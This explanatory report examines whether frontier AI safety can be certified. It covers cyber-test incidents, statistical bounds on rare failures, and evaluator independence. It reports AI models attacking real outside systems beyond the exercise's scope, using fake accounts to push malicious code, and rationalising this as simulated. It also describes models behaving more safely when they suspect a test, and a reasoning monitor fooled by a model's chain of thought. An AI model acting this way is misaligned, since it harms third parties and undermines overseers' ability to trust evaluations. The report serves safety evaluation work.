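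The models responded to their mistake in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the error. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

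Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried Anthropic most. The model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to the database of a real security company. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that everything was simulated.

At first, Anthropic accepted that explanation. Its July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and admitted that it had been wrong to rely "solely on what Claude said it believed".

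The company had tested the explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

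For certification, the assessment's most important statement is that Anthropic's pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier tests and reported them in system cards. But it had never tested models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test.

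These incidents happened in tests, so they are odd evidence about how models behave in use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says that the cyber classifiers on its public model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A certificate could take those classifiers into account if it covered the public product, but not if it covered only the model itself.

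Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about using that figure to predict real-world behavior. It has also given the evaluation group METR access to investigate the incidents independently.

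In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused its staff's use of a new model, built for long tasks, after failures that its earlier tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. That is good evidence that the new tests predict behavior in use, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had been observed.

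### Replaying the British incident

The AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The testers had enabled internet access on purpose, unlike in the earlier cases.

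In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose developer had no part in the test, and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

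To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation without internet access. A model on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work to free up memory. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

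After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. Even when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and wrongly predicted that it would stay within them.

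Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the developer was fake were often poor. The project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the developer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of justification that they judged invalid, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may encourage it, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

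The same habit weakens monitoring. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's monitors that watch and block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios to see how common the behaviour is. Each scenario gave the model a cyber challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers then counted how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

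| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. Opus 4.8 often ran out of memory before the end and might have scored higher in a longer test.

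Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero in the new scenarios, but for different stated reasons. The main reason in Opus 5.5's responses was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The reasons in GPT-5.5's responses were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well go further if those were removed. It frequently continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, which began with an attack already under way, whereas the new scenarios left the model to start one. Certification based on the new scenarios alone would have given GPT-5.5 a perfect score despite its behavior in the replay.

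Results for the later Claude models also depend heavily on the set-up. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulation, whereas the institute's scenarios gave rates of 1% and 0.3%. The two tests counted different actions in different situations, so both results could be right. But if a certificate allowed a rate of up to 5%, both models would pass the institute's test and fail Anthropic's.

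### Better training or better guessing?

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the British incident. They agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models compared and that newer Claude models misbehaved much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute said it could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

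There is some evidence for both explanations. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. The institute found that the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to identify its scenarios as alignment tests, and that models that suspected a test generally did not attack. Anthropic's result does not show which explanation is right, because a model could have recognised the separate test too.

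Some arithmetic shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a model suspects an alignment test in a share *a* of its runs, and misbehaves at rate *r*₁ when it suspects and *r*₀ when it does not. The test then measures

*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀.

In real use, models should be suspicious less often, so the rate will be closer to *r*₀. In the strongest version of the institute's worry, Mythos 5.1 never misbehaves when it is suspicious and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5, at a rate of 60%. It would then have to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs to produce the measured rate of 0.3%. That is possible, since a model can be suspicious without writing it down, but some real improvement seems likelier.

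The improvement may still be smaller than it looks. If Mythos 5.1 was suspicious in 90% of runs and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the remaining runs was 3%, which is ten times what the test reported but still a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate. Both Anthropic's claim that training had helped and the institute's distrust of the reported rate would then be justified. The institute says that the two teams shared findings throughout.

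More replays of the same kind will not show which explanation is right, because newer models may be both better behaved and better at detecting tests. A more useful experiment would keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about it, as OpenAI did in November when it told models different things about a test's purpose. cheema wants Anthropic to routinely report the direction and size of the effect. This would help a certifier more than another measure of how often models notice they are being tested.

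### Which way does the error run?

Evaluation awareness is only one of the things that can separate a test result from behaviour in use.

| Difference between test and use | Effect on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspects that somebody is checking its conduct | Looks safer than it is | Possibly the later Claude models in the institute's scenarios (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
| The model thinks that nothing is real | May look more dangerous than it is | GPT-6 Astra's 32% (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
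| The simulation reproduces the product badly | Either | Calculator hacking, forecast 21 times too low (Williams and colleagues) |
| Testers never thought of the situation | Looks safer than it is | Mythos 5 before its release (Anthropic) |
| Testers switch off the product's safeguards | Looks more dangerous than the product is | The cyber tests of July 2026 (Anthropic) |

How a certifier can use a test result depends on whether the test makes models look safer or less safe than they are in use. If the test is known to make them look less safe, a pass is strong evidence of safety and a failure is a reason to investigate. Developers may complain about false alarms, but the public is protected. If the test makes models look safer, a pass is weak evidence and only a failure is informative. If nobody knows which way the test errs, neither result can support a certification decision, however precise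 the score is.

A certifier also cannot assume that tests err in the same direction for every kind of harm. OpenAI's November comparison suggests that agent safety tests were harsher than real use for the six models it covered, which a developer could cite as a reason to trust a pass. But Anthropic's audits understated the one behaviour that led Mythos 5 to attack real companies. Tests can be too harsh on average and still miss the most damaging failure, so the certifier would need evidence about the direction of error for each kind of harm the certificate covers.

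## How much testing would show that a severe failure is rare enough?

Even if a test perfectly predicted how a system behaves in use, a certifier would still have to decide how many times to run it, and for severe failures that number is usually very large.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, that no trial's result affects another's, and that the trials are a random sample of real use. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

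*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system that fails more often than the limit has less than a 5% chance of completing the tests without a failure.

An agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, an agent used a billion times a day could fail a thousand times a day.

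| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Statistics cannot determine which row is good enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system only if the upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than a publicly chosen figure, and compares choosing that figure to setting a speed limit.

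The rule also rejects many good systems. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only about a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit. Testers can allow a failure if they run more trials (with one failure in *n* trials, the limit is about 4.7/*n*). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets the number of trials by limiting both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one.

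Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that current safety benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur considers a benchmark with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. If none of the prompts produces harmful output, the odds that the model's rate of harmful output is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about 14-fold. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter.

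### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer.

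Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone could not supply such evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

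Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

so there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t*₀ hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more clean hours must already have seen a billion.

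Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given mean time to failure was 22 times that mean after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. Testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

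Engineers can also claim a very low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. If three programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, provided that their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli showed how easily engineers could wrongly assume independence. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

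Layered AI safeguards can also fail together, because an odd request that confuses the model may well confuse the classifier too. If the model wrongly answers one harmful request in a thousand and the classifier misses one in a thousand, the share that gets past both could be close to one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million a developer might be tempted to claim.

Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the 1993 argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stressed that what testers can show depends on the system and the budget, so the 1993 papers did not set a universal limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

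AI testers are in much the same position. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to forecast its models' behaviour, so three million trials of a single reply are feasible. Three million one-hour agent tasks would take about 12 days with 10,000 copies running at once. Grading the results is harder. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, three million trials produce 3,000 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all before concluding that no failures occurred.

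### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars, by contrast, have had enough real use to answer some of these questions. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

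Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate is harder. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

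By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (roughly 180 instead of 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and Waymo publishes the data so others can check them.

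The same miles are not yet enough to show a lower death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo was no worse than average. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths alone, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

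The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and covers only cities without appreciable snow. Analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures combine many software releases, so they describe Waymo's average record rather than the record of the version now on the road. They also put no useful limit on the probability of an event that could strike the whole fleet at once, such as a cyberattack, because 271 million miles driven by cars running the same software are not 271 million independent chances for it to happen.

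Kalra and Paddock were writing about proof before release, so Waymo's record does not refute them. Most of Waymo's evidence came from carrying paying passengers, and a certifier deciding whether to approve the first driverless ride would not have had it. A chatbot developer could also measure everyday failures after release, with plenty of data. But waiting for enough cases to estimate a rate would be unacceptable for a failure that helps somebody start an epidemic.

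Waymo also has an agreed unit of exposure, the mile, and federal rules require it to report crashes in which anyone alleges an injury. AI developers have no equivalent unit, and they may never hear about harm that their products cause.

### Test items that resemble one another

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but test questions are often variants of one another. Suppose that testers write 300 harmful requests and have a language model reword each one ten ways. If the model being tested nearly always refuses all ten versions when it refuses one, the 3,000 prompts provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.1%.

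Statistical guidance on this problem is improving. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for the wider population are larger because the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. A certificate would nearly always need to cover the wider population.

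Keller and colleagues tried their methods on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. They recommend a type of statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This could help a certifier decide how to spend its testing budget. If a system's results vary mostly between questions, testers learn more from new questions than from repeating old ones.

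Bean and colleagues' review found that most benchmark makers do not yet follow even the simpler advice. NIST also published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, with comments due by March 2026. Both documents are mainly about ordinary benchmarks, where models get a fair number of questions wrong. The usual formula for an error bar does not work for rare failures. When a sample contains no failures, the formula gives a width of zero, as if the testers had proved that the system never fails. The upper end should be about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

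### Changes in use and in the model

A system's failure rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of medical conversations and never elsewhere, and one conversation in 10,000 is medical. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If a hospital uses the same model only for medical conversations, the failure rate there is one in a hundred.

More testing of the same kind may not reveal such a problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. The expected number of times testers will encounter the trigger is the number of tests multiplied by the trigger's frequency in them. Srivastava proves that if this number is small, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use. For example, if a trigger appears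 in one test in a million on average, testers who run a million tests have a 37% chance of never encountering it. Real users might encounter it much more often.

Updates can make earlier test results less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers can be sure that a repaired system is as reliable as before only after it has run for a long time without failing. By that standard, three million clean trials of one version of Claude Fable 5 would have given little direct assurance about the version with loosened biology safeguards that replaced it within two months. A certifier could argue that the two versions are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has a convincing measure of the similarity between two pieces of software.

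### When somebody is looking for the failure

The bound fails most seriously for misuse. A rate of one in a million describes how often people encounter a failure when they aren't looking for one. At that rate, an attacker who automates a million independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker publishes the prompt that worked, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

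For misuse, testers should therefore measure how much effort an attack takes. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) does this for the simplest attack, which is to ask the same question repeatedly. It estimates a lower limit on how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. A developer could use that estimate to set usage limits.

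For attacks with several steps, the amount of testing needed depends on how far a failed attempt sets the attacker back. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a common test in which evaluators divide a dangerous task into steps and start an AI agent at each one. In their example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1% over at least 169 attempts in real use. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

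Even those figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each step never rises above what it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test does not check this. An attacker who learns from each failure would violate the assumption.

With human attackers, a certifier can treat each team as one trial. If ten teams of a given skill each spend 100 hours attacking a safeguard and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such team would succeed in 100 hours is 26%. To bring that limit down to 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail. This is a concern because expert red teaming usually involves few teams. The limits also don't apply to a team that spends 200 hours or has better tools.

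Better attackers can make up for a small number of tests. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that campaign fails once, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response on a benchmark testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however often it succeeds. Kaur's figures are invented for illustration, and a certifier would have to measure the real ones, perhaps by having the same team attack models with known weaknesses.

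### Can a certifier manage with fewer trials?

Testers can run far fewer trials if they concentrate on situations where severe failures can occur. Suppose only one use in 10,000 gives a system any opportunity to cause severe harm. If testers run 300 trials in such situations and see no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% in those situations and one in a million over all uses. Random sampling would need three million trials without a failure to establish the same overall limit.

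Waymo uses this approach for deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and tested the company's software in simulations of them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about a harm too rare to measure from mileage, but they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

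The method requires testers to know which situations are dangerous and how often they arise. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes building an explicit model of the conditions of use, then re-weighting existing test results to match it. Re-weighting can correct for a situation that is too common or too rare in the tests, but not for one that is missing from them. For example, it could not have predicted the attacks on real systems by Mythos 5, because Anthropic had never tested Mythos 5 in a comparable situation.

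The other way to need fewer trials is to start with good reasons for confidence. In a Bayesian analysis, the certifier states a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. This is a sound way to combine evidence, but when testing is short, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing. If the observer can test it for only a thousand hours, they essentially have to believe the claim before the test begins.

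A developer's track record is weak evidence that a severe failure is rare enough. If all of a company's previous *n* products met a requirement, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

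Knowledge of how a system works is a better source of assurance. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack a company over the internet, however badly it behaves, and no number of behavioural tests could give the same assurance. Srivastava likewise concludes that where behavioural tests are too weak, safety has to rest on other protections, such as built-in constraints and monitoring in use. These protections can fail too, as the misconfigured internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. But a certifier can check a network connection far more easily than establish how a model will behave in every situation.

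## Are there evaluators who could stand behind a certificate?

A certifier needs the developer to grant access even to check whether an agent can reach the internet. The certifier also needs enough time to examine the system, independence from the company that built it, and the skill to interpret the findings. Evaluators' access improved a good deal in 2026, but most of it still depends on the developer's consent.

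### Days instead of weeks

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some outside testers were getting only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reached before they could finish a large test. With fewer trials, they can establish only a looser upper limit on the failure rate.

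Good test material is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

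METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release (METR, 2026). It could query the model and read its reasoning, and it ran a few tests of its own. But it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR called this a preliminary assessment, which seems right. A certifier could not rely on it, because the developer provided most of the evidence and could edit the summary.

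Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to give the British AI Security Institute access to the model before its release on 1 September, although similar American organisations received it. The institute had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. It tested Mythos 5.1 later, since the model appears in its October study of attacks on outsiders, but by then customers were already using it. In June, American export restrictions had briefly cut off foreign users from two other Anthropic models. A certifier outside the United States could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its work.

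Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the testing periods are short and the connections limited because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". That is a bad position for a certifier, who has to be willing to fail a product and then come back to examine the next one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Testing just before release may also be too late, a worry that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, shares with Barnett and Thiergart.

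In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a remedy for both problems in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

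Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. The agreement is for eight weeks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

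Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and more control over what it wrote, than companies had given in earlier outside evaluations. In October 2026, METR also published a review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, based on extensive access to the monitoring system.

Embedded evaluators can talk to staff, which may matter more than seeing documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

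### Can they stay independent?

Chiodo nevertheless dislikes embedding, because evaluators who have a desk in the building and go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's comparison with banking doesn't fully address this concern. Bank supervisors can also get too close to a bank, but they are officials with legal powers whom the bank cannot dismiss, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

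The critics' other objection is to Anthropic's right to redact. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But it can remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks an evaluator who accepts any right to redact has already lost, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

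The first major test came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

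So the conclusions were published without most of the best evidence. That is a real loss, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which one they would have chosen. It doesn't necessarily rule out certification, since people who rely on a certificate rarely see the evidence behind it, but in a mature system some other body could. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues, suggests giving unredacted reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and at higher levels of scrutiny to an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself.

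METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These reviews are fairly good evidence against capture so far, though embedding had barely begun when the second one appeared.

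Money and personal ties raise further doubts. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI developers, and it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But several of those developers give it the access and free use of models that it needs for its research. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lead investigator of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Defenders reply that the field has always been small and that people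 from AI companies are well qualified to test models. Both points are true, but a certifier could still require a waiting period before anyone examines a former employer.

Accenture has a different conflict of interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may not count as a third party under ISO/IEC's definition.

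Anthropic's own policy proposals are stricter. According to the news site The Decoder, the company wants a law requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A common system would rate and assign evaluators, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. That would remove much of the problem Chan describes, because a tough evaluator would not fear losing the next contract. For now, Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to entrusting oversight to a company that is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) seems to accept part of this objection by asking for legislation that covers embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

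### Who is competent to judge?

Krywko reports that no standard exists for what makes an AI audit rigorous. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice that the company hopes will inform emerging standards. Developers' practical experience is useful, but a certifier could hardly adopt rules written mainly by the companies it examines.

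An accreditation body needs a standard to assess evaluators against. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends an accreditation programme, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

There may also be too few people to accredit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. No group named so far covers everything. METR concentrates on autonomous AI and AI research, and SecureBio on biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the result, as a building contractor does.

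Technical skill includes knowing what a test has left out. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

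Embedding evaluators in an AI company could introduce a new error. The Transluce study of how models adapt to their users found that models tended to answer AI-company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who works through a company's internal tools may look like an employee to the model, so they should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

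Evaluators with deep access also have to keep the company's information confidential. METR has had two security incidents, and a company can reasonably ask how an evaluator will protect its information before it shares any. Letting evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment reduces the security risk but makes them somewhat less independent.

### Would two evaluators agree?

A certificate should mean the same thing whichever competent body issues it. Government institutes have begun to study this through an international network, which started joint testing exercises in 2024. The exercises are mainly meant to help the institutes align their methods, so they have used shared tests. Similar scores on a shared test show that two institutes can run it consistently, but they are weaker evidence that the institutes would agree on whether to certify a model if each chose its own tests.

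There are reasons to expect certifiers to disagree. Mythos 5.1 did far worse in Anthropic's test of attacks on outsiders than in the AI Security Institute's, and two certifiers could easily have chosen different tests. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early-warning threshold even though Anthropic had shared a private version of its risk report and much other data. Better access would not have settled that disagreement, because they interpreted the evidence differently.

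A certification body could measure how often evaluators disagree by having two teams independently assess the same model against the same requirement. If their verdicts often differed, developers would have good reason to look for an evaluator who would pass their model.

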